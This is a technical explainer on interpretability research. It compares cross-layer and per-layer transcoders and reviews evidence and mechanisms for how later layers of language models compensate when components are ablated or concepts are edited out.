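A graph with few error nodes can still be wrong about cause and effect. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the original model on 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the changes in later features and the influence shown in the graph. This figure somewhat overstates the graph's accuracy, because direct effects are almost certain to agree when attention is held fixed, so only the indirect effects test the graph. In a broader test, they made the same change to the local replacement model and to the original. The resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore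 more reliable for predicting an edit's effect on the next few layers than on the model's final layers.

### Cost and the division of sparsity

A CLT for $L$ layers needs $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices, compared with $L$ for per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and that training one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, on three times as much text, would take 3,844 hours.

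Researchers outside Anthropic can now train CLTs with open software. Draye, Palit and colleagues (*CLT-Forge*, preprint, March 2026) trained one on Llama-3.2-1B, a 16-layer model with about one billion parameters, in 17 hours on eight H100s. The CLT has 65,536 features per layer. By the formula above, it has 136 decoder matrices and about 20 billion weights in total, roughly 20 times as many as the Llama model. Compression reduced the stored training activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and the Llama model. These scores can't be compared with Ameisen's because the models and prompts differ.

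A CLT also has to divide its active features among layers, and some layers are much harder to reconstruct than others. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, preprint, November 2026) compares ways of doing this on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. The simplest method keeps the 10 strongest features at every layer. The paper's own method pools the features of all layers and keeps the 360 with the highest scores, where a feature's score is its activation times the length of its joined decoder vectors.

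| Method | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Unused features | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| 10 per layer | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| 360 over all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Pooling improves reconstruction only slightly over a fixed number of features per layer, but it improves the replacement score more. JumpReLU does worst on reconstruction despite using more features. But Zhuo and colleagues trained it with a different sparsity penalty from Ameisen's, and it never reached its target of 360, so the table doesn't show that Ameisen's own training method is this far behind. The pooled method also fixes the number of active features in advance, so it can easily skip calculations for inactive ones, which made each training step 2.9 times as fast.

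The pooled CLT used 14.4 features at layer 16, where reconstruction is hard, and only 0.9 at the last layer. The last nine layers did worse than with a fixed number of features per layer. Layer 3 received 13.8 features even though early layers are easy to reconstruct. Zhuo and colleagues think this happens because early features can write to every later layer with little extra penalty, which is also the basis of the main objection to CLTs.

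### Crediting an early feature with later work

The CLT reproduces every MLP output in the French example but gets the mechanism wrong. Projecting out $(1,0)$ after layer 5 removes the whole French signal from the model, but in the replacement model the output $(0,3)$ remains because it comes directly from the layer 5 feature. A researcher relying on the CLT would conclude that the concept needs a second edit at layer 6, when one edit at layer 5 is enough.

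The training loss favours this mistaken account. With activations of 1 and $c=1$, the single feature has a penalty of $\tanh(\sqrt{10})\approx1.00$, while a faithful description needs one feature at each layer, for a total penalty of $\tanh(1)+\tanh(3)\approx1.76$.

*Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) makes this argument. It was posted on the forum LessWrong, and the ICML machine-learning conference later listed a version of it. Lange and colleagues built a toy network to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Because they set the weights by hand, they know that the first layer computes the two XORs and a single neuron in the second layer combines them.

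A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table, including one for each of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true. A per-layer transcoder was equally accurate but used second-layer features, which took the results of the XORs as input, as the real neuron does.

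One reader objected that a single layer can compute this function, so a one-layer account may be harmless. Lange and colleagues replied that a CLT is supposed to show how the model solved the task, and their model used two steps. Another reader suggested testing inputs other than true and false, since the case would be stronger if the CLT gave wrong outputs there. Lange and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation, which is that the task has very few inputs. A language model has far more, so a lookup table may be impractical there, in which case training would have to find the intermediate steps.

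Their evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 Small, a CLT often had over three times as many active features at the first layer as at later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained in a matched setup had similar numbers at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions in CLT graphs came from the first two layers, but in per-layer transcoder graphs they were spread fairly evenly across the layers. The CLT and the transcoders for Gemma came from different teams, so differences in training may explain some of that contrast.

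The two methods can also give different explanations of the same prediction. Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. The per-layer graph includes late-layer features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" in the real licence and shifted the prediction towards participles such as "publishing" and "printing" in an invented one. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to these features in the CLT's graph, which makes the completion look like pure memorisation. The steering result suggests that the CLT left out something the model can use. But Lange and colleagues concede that the model may really have memorised this passage, and that the per-layer transcoders may have added structure that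 isn't in the model.

Ameisen and colleagues had noted the same risk. In the per-layer graph for Copenhagen, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two concepts then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT's graph doesn't show this reinforcement. If it happens in the model itself, removing only the early Copenhagen signal might leave enough of the Denmark signal to restore some of the Copenhagen signal.

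Lange and colleagues would prefer to penalize the sum of the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, as the original crosscoder penalty does, but they hadn't tested this. A commenter who tried it on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers. The tanh in the penalty may partly explain this. In the French example, summing the lengths raises the single feature's penalty only from $\tanh(3.16)$ to $\tanh(4)$, and both are close to 1. Another proposal would let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would also reduce the computing resources needed for training.

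To settle the question for a particular feature, Lange and colleagues recommend blocking what the later layer receives from the earlier one and checking whether the later layer's contribution remains.

### Per-layer transcoders compared

A per-layer transcoder can't skip a layer, because it predicts one MLP's output from that MLP's own input, but it can still misrepresent what happens inside the layer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each input separately. On varied data, they learned the right features. When 5% of the training examples were copies of one data point with three nonzero inputs, the transcoder added a feature for that point, although the original layer treats it like any other. Using one feature instead of three lowers the sparsity penalty, so training favours memorising the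 point.

Olah reduced the problem by also training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Two mechanisms can give the same outputs on every training example and still have different Jacobians. The fix worked in the toy model, but Olah calls the results very preliminary and doubts that an exact match would be desirable in a real model.

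Real per-layer transcoders fail much of this test. The preprint *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 of them for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Many of their features are near-copies of single MLP neurons, with closely matching encoder and decoder directions. In late layers of Gemma 3 models, these copies make up 58% to 83% of all feature activations. They also account for most of the transcoders' agreement with the MLP's Jacobian. The remaining features match the Jacobian poorly and differ more between training runs. The intermediate steps in a per-layer graph therefore need their own causal tests before anyone uses them to show that a CLT is wrong.

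Whether CLTs or per-layer transcoders perform better depends on the measure. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with the same training compute, CLTs did better on some measures and about as well on others. When they perturbed features, the two kinds of replacement model matched the direction of the original model's response about equally well. The per-layer version had smaller errors one layer after the change, but with the largest dictionaries its errors grew slightly faster with depth. The preprint *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports very similar accuracy when either kind replaces the MLPs in an image model.

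Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested a method without a learned dictionary, which kept only the most active neurons on each token and used a trained linear map to correct the MLP's output. This changed the model's predictions less than transcoders did, but reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. The neurons also did worse on narrow concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself in 76% of cases, while the best neuron almost never was. A researcher who wants to remove such a specific concept may therefore find a transcoder feature for it but no single neuron.

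## How much later layers compensate for an ablation

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so researchers measure compensation by ablating part of the model itself and letting the later layers recompute their outputs. Researchers first found compensation this way in 2022, while checking an explanation of how a small model chooses between two names.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The task, indirect object identification (IOI), is to finish a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other. For example, "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". The model's score is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 sentences, the score averaged 3.56, and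 the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

Some of the model's heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, and others use this signal to steer later attention away from that name. Three "name mover" heads near the end of the network then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy the name to the last position, which raises its logit. Two "negative name movers" lower the logit of the name they attend to.

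Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. This keeps the grammatical information but removes the names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, to about 3.4, much less than we would expect if the name movers produced the answer.

After the ablation, other heads wrote the right name. Wang and colleagues labelled eight of them backup name movers, using a cutoff they call arbitrary. Four behaved much like the original name movers. Two copied both names equally, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to follow the subject of the clause. The negative name movers changed too: they lowered the right name's logit less, and one began to raise it.

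Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect again in the preprint *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The logit difference started at 2.57 and fell by 0.28, or 11%, when they ablated the three name movers. Ablating the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, as one would expect if one group compensates for the loss of the other.

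Gong and colleagues also tested whether any disruption of similar size would bring out the same backups. Their method ranks heads by how much the damage from ablating each one increases after a chosen set of heads is removed. After the name movers were removed, a backup head outranked a non-backup head about 94% of the time. They then searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage and overall change to the output. For these sets, the figure was 40%, slightly worse than chance. The response therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much the ablation disrupts the model.

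Compensation can reverse a ranking of heads by importance. In *Slaying the Hydra*, another preprint, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) replaced heads' outputs with their values on an alternative prompt and measured the loss. The name movers scored 0.14 and the backups 0.74, so the backups looked more important. The researchers then held random subsets of the downstream heads at their ordinary values and averaged the results over many subsets. The name movers now scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

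"Backup" is also a somewhat misleading name for the backup heads, which scored 0.74. A head that did nothing until the name movers failed would have scored about zero.

### The Hydra effect in a larger model

Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation was caused by dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step so that the network learns to work without them. But the Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout, and its later layers still compensated. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for compensation, though it may have contributed in GPT-2.

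McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played professionally. On each prompt, they ablated the attention layers and MLPs one at a time at the last position and measured the effect on the logit of the token that the intact model considered most likely. For most prompts and layers, the total effect of the ablation was smaller than the direct effect, the opposite of what they had expected.

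In one example, ablating attention layer 18 substantially increased the contribution of attention layer 20. This response is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. The contributions of the other attention layers barely changed. Several later MLPs, which had been lowering the logit of the answer, lowered it less.

To add up these responses, let $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ be a layer's direct effect on the logit after the ablation minus its direct effect before. The compensatory effect of ablating attention layer $m$ in a model with $L$ layers is

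$$\mathrm{CE}_m=\sum_{\ell=m+1}^{L}\Delta\mathrm{DE}(\mathrm{Attn}_\ell)+\sum_{\ell=m}^{L}\Delta\mathrm{DE}(\mathrm{MLP}_\ell).$$

The second sum starts at $m$ because the MLP in layer $m$ comes after its attention. For an ablated MLP, both sums start at $m+1$. Apart from changes in normalisation, the compensatory effect is the indirect effect of the ablation, with the opposite sign to the direct effect.

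Suppose an attention layer adds 2 to the logit of the answer. After its ablation, a later attention layer's contribution rises from 0.5 to 1.5, and a later MLP's contribution rises from $-1$ to $-0.6$. The compensatory effect is $1+0.4=1.4$, which is 70% of the 2 lost, so the logit falls by only 0.6.

The 70% is about the share McGrath and colleagues found at the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. It is a share of the contribution that the ablation removed, so it can't be compared with the 5% from GPT-2, which is the fall in the model's whole logit difference.

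For each attention layer, they also fitted a line that predicts the compensatory effect on a prompt from the layer's direct effect on that prompt. The line's slope estimates the share of the loss that later layers restore. It was below one at every layer past layer 13, so ablating these layers still lowered the logit, but by much less than it would have without compensation.

At layer 23 of 32, compensation explained 92% of the variance. Later layers very predictably made up for more on prompts where layer 23 had been contributing more. The 92% is not the share of the logit that they restored.

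The relationship was much weaker at both ends of the network, because early layers had almost no direct effect to compensate for and the last layers had few layers after them to respond. Attention accounted for considerably more of the response to ablating early layers than to ablating layer 23, where nearly all of the response came from MLPs that opposed the answer less. Compensation for layer 23 was the most predictable in the study, but most of it was not the Hydra effect in the strict sense, in which a later attention layer contributes more.

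### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole attention layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated one head at a time on general text. They tested several Pythia models, two sizes of GPT-2, and Llama-7B, usually on a million tokens for the smaller models. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and followed the logit of the correct next token. Their measure is

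$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}},$$

where the first term is the change in the logit and the second is the change in the head's own direct effect.

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, and its replacement adds nothing. The change in its direct effect is $-0.5$. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$, or 60% of the loss. Other outcomes for the same head would be:

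| Change in logit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| $-0.7$ | $-0.2$ | Later components do worse and add to the loss |
| $-0.5$ | 0 | No compensation |
| $-0.2$ | 0.3 | Partial compensation |
| 0 | 0.5 | Full compensation |
| $+0.1$ | 0.6 | Overshoot: the ablation improves the prediction |

For a head that lowers the correct logit, the signs reverse, so negative self-repair means that later components offset its removal. The measure is based on the final logit, so it also includes the effect of the final normalisation. In some Pythia models, only that normalisation follows the last layer's heads, yet some of those heads still showed self-repair.

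Most heads contribute directly on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. On these tokens, in every model family, later components compensated when many of the heads in the later layers were ablated. On average the compensation was incomplete, so the logit still fell by a small but noticeable amount.

Compensation varies widely around the average. Two heads in the late layers of Pythia-410M showed compensation on average, but the amount on individual tokens ranged from almost none to more than the head had contributed. For two other late heads, the direct effect did not clearly predict how ablation would change the logit. One of them had substantial direct effects, which suggests that later components made up for nearly all of its loss.

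The choice of replacement text, which also affected McGrath and colleagues' results, may cause some of this noise. But it can't easily explain why heads also differed from one another on average. Rushing and Nanda reject any simple rule, such as later components restoring 70% of every late head's contribution.

They are equally cautious about giving a percentage for a single head. If the head contributes 0.01 to a token's logit and the logit happens to move by 0.1, the percentage would be enormous, and a few such tokens can dominate an average. The 70% from Chinchilla is best read as a summary for whole layers on one kind of prompt. There is no reason to expect the same figure for other components or texts.

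Rushing and Nanda's anecdotal impression is that later components don't compensate for ablating previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before, or induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. They also saw some of GPT-2's backup name movers move names on general text when nothing was ablated. This fits the substantial score that Vaidyanathan and colleagues later measured for those heads.

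Rushing and Nanda think partial compensation is a limited problem for researchers who only want to know which heads matter, because a few heads are far more important than the rest and should still stand out after losing part of their measured effect. That may hold on general text, but it fails for the name movers in GPT-2, which scored well below their backups. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge this risk on narrow tasks, where compensation can be complete or can overshoot.

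### Compensation in newer models

Most of the evidence from newer models comes from 2026 preprints, and it shows that compensation occurs more clearly than it shows how large the effect is. Gong and colleagues applied their method to eight models other than GPT-2, from six architecture families. They started with an incomplete list of the heads behind a behaviour and added the heads whose importance grew most when the listed heads were removed. In all eight models, this completed the list better than adding the same number of random heads. In a separate test, the growth in a head's importance agreed in direction with a direct measurement of repair in 11 of 12 held-out cases.

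Vaidyanathan and colleagues looked for the heads behind five tasks, including two-digit addition and keeping track of objects in a story, in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from 2025. Holding downstream heads at their ordinary values helped most on Qwen3, so interactions between heads apparently distort its ablation results too. Both findings concern how well a method finds the right heads, and neither gives the share of a lost logit that later layers restore.

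In the preprint *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) come closer to measuring the size of the effect. They asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether short factual statements were true or false. In each model, much of the verdict depended on one or two MLP neurons. Replacing these neurons' values with those from a matched statement with the opposite answer cut the margin between "true" and "false" by 53% to 57%. The later layers could still adjust to the change, so any compensation was far from complete.

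Ahmad and colleagues then changed the neurons' signal in steps and measured how 81 directions in later layers responded. Of these, 52 compensated by moving against the change, 16 moved with it and added to the damage, and 13 showed no reliable response. These proportions may not hold for the later layers as a whole, because the researchers chose the 81 directions for their links to words about truth and falsity.

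In many models, later layers also counteract earlier ones without any ablation. In the preprint *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), Patrawala, Feng and colleagues compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the outputs of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about $-0.2$, so on average each layer partly reversed the one before. When they changed how much a layer contributed, the next layer adjusted its reversal.

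In such a model, ablating a layer may also remove part of the next layer's opposition to it, which would look like compensation. But Patrawala and colleagues didn't find the pattern in GPT-2, where compensation is best documented. They also measured whole output vectors, and two layers can write opposing vectors without having opposite effects on any particular token's logit.

### A restored logit and a restored concept

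In the studies of GPT-2, Chinchilla and Pythia, researchers removed a component and measured the logits of one or two tokens. Editing a concept is a different intervention because the aim is to remove information. In the IOI sentence, ablating the name movers removes three heads that copy "Mary" to the end, but the name is still in the residual stream at the position where it first appeared, and the backup heads can copy it from there. If a researcher instead deleted the name from the activations at that position, the backup heads would have nothing to copy, unless the name survived along another direction or at another token.

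The logit can also recover without the removed information coming back. Suppose an MLP normally lowers the answer's logit by 1 and, after an ablation, lowers it by only 0.3. The logit gains 0.7 although no layer has written the answer again. A later layer could also rebuild the concept in the residual stream without changing the next token's logit. None of these measurements would detect this, even though the rebuilt concept could influence later tokens.

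The measures also capture little about components that work indirectly. The heads that steer attention away from "John" matter because the name movers use their signal. A later head might restore that signal, but Rushing and Nanda designed their measure to detect repair of a head's direct effect on the logit, and they call this a strong limitation of their work.

After McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, most later attention layers contributed almost exactly what they had before. They suggested that those layers might never have used the features that the ablated layer would have written, or that the layer that compensated for the logit might also have supplied the missing features to the layers after it. They left open which explanation was right, but suggested that ablating several layers in combination could help to answer the question.

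## What causes the compensation

When later layers make up for an ablation, the model may or may not still have the signal that the ablation removed. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy model. An early component writes $x$, which normally equals some input value $u$. A later component adds $f(x,u)$, so the output is $y=x+f(x,u)$. Ablating the early component sets $x$ to 0. The output stays the same under either of these rules:

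$$f=-x\;\;\text{(erasure)},\qquad f=\begin{cases}0&\text{if }x=u\\u&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\;\;\text{(self-repair)}.$$

With $u=2$, the two rules give:

| | Early component | Later component | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, ordinary run | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Erasure, after ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair, ordinary run | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Self-repair, after ablation | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In both cases the ablation has a direct effect of −2 and a total effect of 0, so the measured compensation is the same. With erasure, the signal never reached the output and the ablation removes what was left of it, so a researcher trying to remove the concept would have succeeded. With self-repair, the output contains the signal both before and after the ablation, so the researcher would have failed.

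Real models show a mixture of the two, plus a contribution from normalisation that fits neither rule.

### Normalisation

The final normalisation can restore part of a logit even if an experimenter freezes every later head and MLP. It divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. If an ablation shortens the stream, the factor falls to $S'$, so everything that remains in the stream is larger after the division than it was without the ablation.

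Rushing and Nanda derive the size of this effect for a head that has only the final normalisation after it. The new logit comes from the old stream plus the change in the head's output, both divided by $S'$ instead of $S$. Subtracting the old logit gives

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

The first term is the compensation, and the second is the loss of the head's contribution, slightly magnified. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 1 of that, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is $0.02\times10=0.2$ and the second is $-1.02$, so the logit falls by 0.82 instead of 1. A 2% change in the stream's length matters because it rescales the whole logit, which is usually much larger than one head's contribution.

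Ablation tends to shorten the residual stream vector because components often write in similar directions. A head that strongly supports the correct token probably writes in a similar direction to much of the rest of the stream, while its replacement output, taken from unrelated text, probably doesn't. Rushing and Nanda checked this on a head in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The normalisation factor fell on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in the same model's last layer, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been supporting that token.

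Normalisation's general contribution to self-repair has been estimated as the total self-repair minus the changes in all later heads and MLPs. On each head's top 2% of tokens, this remainder averaged around 30% of the head's direct effect across many layers.

Rushing and Nanda warn against treating the 30% as precise. On many tokens the remainder was larger than the head's entire direct effect, so they limited each token's share to between 0% and 100%. An average of 30% could therefore mean that normalisation restores 30% of the loss on every token, or that it restores all of the loss on 30% of tokens and none on the rest. The paper also describes the figure as a share of the self-repair in some places and as a share of the direct effect in others, and these differ whenever compensation is partial.

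Normalisation can't restore a deleted concept, because it multiplies all the logits by nearly the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. But projecting out a direction shortens the residual stream at that layer, just as ablating a head does, so normalisation makes the edit look weaker than it was. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the normalisation factors during an ablation, or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the stream's length most.

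### Anti-erasure

Suppose an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later component, which reads the early one's output, subtracts $0.7x$. Together they contribute $0.3x$. If an experimenter ablates the early component, the later one no longer subtracts anything, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. Anti-erasure requires a causal link between the two components. If a third component controlled both, ablating the first would leave the subtraction in place, and the logit would fall by the full $x$.

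The late MLPs in McGrath and colleagues' Chinchilla model compensated in this way. Rushing and Nanda traced anti-erasure to single neurons. In Pythia-160M, they ablated a head just before the last MLP and looked at the tokens where that MLP compensated most. The neuron that compensated most usually had a negative direct effect before the ablation and a less negative one after it. The MLP as a whole often strongly supported the right token, so measuring only the whole layer would have hidden the neuron's negative effect.

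A few neurons can account for a lot of the compensation. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in each MLP, but when Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in the model's second-to-last attention layer, the neuron that compensated most restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

But these neurons explain only part of the compensation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the neurons in the last MLP barely change, and that the other 40% make small changes that largely cancel out. The compensating neurons also differ from prompt to prompt. In the Pythia experiment, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens. A researcher therefore can't prevent anti-erasure by deleting one fixed set of neurons.

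Attention heads can cancel signals too. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, one of the two "negative name movers" in the task with Mary and John. When earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers the token's logit. McDougall and colleagues attribute 76.9% of the head's impact to this behavior.

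If the name movers no longer predict "Mary", the head has less to suppress, so the logit of "Mary" recovers somewhat although nothing has copied the name again. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in a narrow task to copy suppression and the rest to other mechanisms. They also suggest that a model learns copy suppression because simply copying earlier words makes it overconfident, and suppressing some of that copying brings its probabilities closer to how often it is right. On this account, the head is useful in ordinary runs, and compensation is a side effect.

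### Backup computation

Anti-erasure can't explain everything that happens after an ablation. The contribution of a component that only cancels a signal can rise from negative to zero at most, but GPT-2's backup name movers contributed positively to the correct name.

Rushing and Nanda suggest the iterative inference hypothesis as a possible explanation. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds an estimate of the next token, and each layer updates it to reduce the remaining error. An early component writes a signal for a task, such as copying a name, that several later heads can perform. The first head to read the signal performs the task and writes that it is complete, which keeps the other heads inactive. Ablating that first head leaves the task signal in the stream, and a later head performs the task instead.

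Two experiments give some support. In the first, Rushing and Nanda added a head's output back into the stream that head reads. One head in GPT-2 Medium then contributed less to the right token, and its contribution fell further as they added more. This is consistent with the head's output including a sign that its task is complete. However, other heads contributed more when they read their own output, and some contributed less in some cases and more in others.

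In the second experiment, the backup heads in GPT-2 received the residual stream that the name movers read, in place of their own input, and began to copy names. Both groups therefore seem to respond to the same cue. But the swap also removes the outputs of every head and MLP in between, so it doesn't show which of those outputs had been keeping the backup heads from copying names.

The model does not appear to compensate for previous-token and induction heads, possibly because it relies on them in nearly every text. This counts against the hypothesis. Some circuits, including the one for the name task, also depend on a fixed sequence of different steps. Rushing and Nanda think many heads may not work iteratively, and they call the hypothesis speculative.

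It is also unclear why training would produce spare capacity, since ablations don't occur in ordinary use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks a component, which would favour networks that can work without it. They call this "natural dropout", after the deliberate dropout that their model was trained without. They also mention superposition as an alternative explanation, but test neither.

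### Standing counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single explanation, and that the response to an ablation comes from an always-active link between components. They point out that an ordinary ablation compares the network only before and after a signal is removed. A component that switches on when the signal disappears and one that always responds in proportion to the signal would both change, so an experimenter has to vary the signal in steps to tell them apart.

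They did this with the neurons behind each model's true-or-false verdict. Let $a$ be a verdict neuron's activation on a statement and $a'$ its activation on the statement's partner, which has the opposite answer, with midpoint $m=(a+a')/2$ and contrast $\Delta=a'-a$. The experimenters set the neuron to

$$a(\lambda)=m-\frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta,$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose. A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, which doesn't distinguish true from false, and a dose of −1 gives it the partner's activation.

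Every ordinary ablation corresponds to a dose. Replacing the activation with a value $v$ is a dose of $2(m-v)/\Delta$. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on the true statement and 0 on the false one. Zero ablation then reverses the signal on the true statement (a dose of −1) and does nothing on the false one (a dose of 1). If the two activations are 6 and 4, zero ablation gives doses of −5 and 5, far outside the neuron's range on either statement.

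Resample ablation controls the size of the intervention even less. Replacing an activation with one from a statement with the same answer leaves the signal roughly unchanged, while using one from a statement with the opposite answer roughly reverses it. Some of the noise in ablation experiments may therefore come from mixing interventions of very different sizes.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution of a later direction $r$, such as a neuron or one channel of an attention head. They replaced its activation with the one it has on the partner statement, whose verdict neurons they had set to the same dose, and recorded how much of the margin for the right answer was lost. The contribution approximately follows a straight line:

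$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda.$$

At dose 0, the verdict neurons have the same activation on both statements, so $\mathrm{own}_r$ must come from information that reaches the direction by other routes. The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how the direction responds to the verdict neurons. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight, which contributes more as the verdict neurons' signal is withdrawn, and one with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on.

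A neuron in the last layer of Mistral 7B has an $\mathrm{own}_r$ of about −0.39 and a slope of about −0.40:

| Dose | Contribution to the right answer |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary run) | −0.79 |
| 0 (no signal) | −0.39 |
| −1 (signal reversed) | 0.01 |

In the normal run, this neuron opposes the right answer, and removing the signal halves its opposition. At still lower doses, it supports the right answer. By then the verdict neurons are pushing hard for the wrong answer, so the neuron is still opposing them rather than acting as a backup.

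Across the four models, 68 of the 81 directions had a reliable slope. The 52 that compensated are counterweights, and the 16 that added to the damage are relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. Ahmad and colleagues found the same responses in versions of the models without instruction tuning, so instruction tuning can't be the cause.

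A straight line fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 with a typical error of 9% of a direction's full range of response. This is evidence against a component that does nothing until most of the signal has gone. A slightly curved line predicted the new points better, so the relationship may not be exactly straight. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses levelled off.

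The size of a later component's slope also depends on the model's weights. The slope tended to be larger when the directions the component reads more closely matched a verdict neuron's output direction, with a rank correlation between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This supports a permanent link, though the weights don't show whether the slope is positive or negative. The same match predicts how much a direction contributes in the ordinary run, so it may not be specific to compensation.

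The name task in GPT-2 Small is a second test, using components that other researchers had chosen. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal from two name movers in layer 9. Seven of the ten listed heads in later layers followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The copy-suppression head was by far the strongest, with a slope of −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next strongest. Two of the other three heads barely responded. The third had a curved response that became nearly straight when the experimenters also controlled the copy-suppression head. It apparently receives most of the signal through that head.

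Normalisation explains very little of these results. Ahmad and colleagues took one strong counterweight from each of Llama, Gemma and Qwen and calculated how much of the change in its contribution could come from rescaling. Rescaling could account for at most 4.5% of the change, and in half of the comparisons it would have changed the contribution in the wrong direction. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because swapping in the partner's activation replaces one signal with another and so needn't shorten the stream as a deletion does. Ahmad and colleagues say that their audit doesn't carry over to deletions.

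Apart from the ten heads in GPT-2, all the evidence for the law comes from one true-or-false task, measured at a single token. The preprint also doesn't rule out that a component inactive in the ordinary run becomes active after an ablation.

### Reserve or released opposition

Researchers disagree about whether ablating a signal activates a backup component or quiets a later component that was already opposing the signal. Both mechanisms can produce the same fall in the logit, but their effects differ when a researcher removes the signal and the later component together.

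Suppose the margin for an answer is 4, and the signal to be removed contributes 2 of that. The three numbers in each cell below are the contributions of the signal, the later component and the rest of the model.

| Edit | Later component is a counterweight | Later component is a reserve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 − 1 + 3 = 4 | 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 |
| Remove the signal | 0 + 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Remove the later component | 2 + 0 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 |
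| Remove both | 0 + 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 |

If the later component is a counterweight, removing it along with the signal doesn't lower the margin further, because removing the signal already made it inactive. The remaining margin of 3 comes from elsewhere in the model, and weakening the answer further requires finding that source. If the component is a reserve, removing both lowers the margin by another 1, so the edit has to include the reserve or the information it uses.

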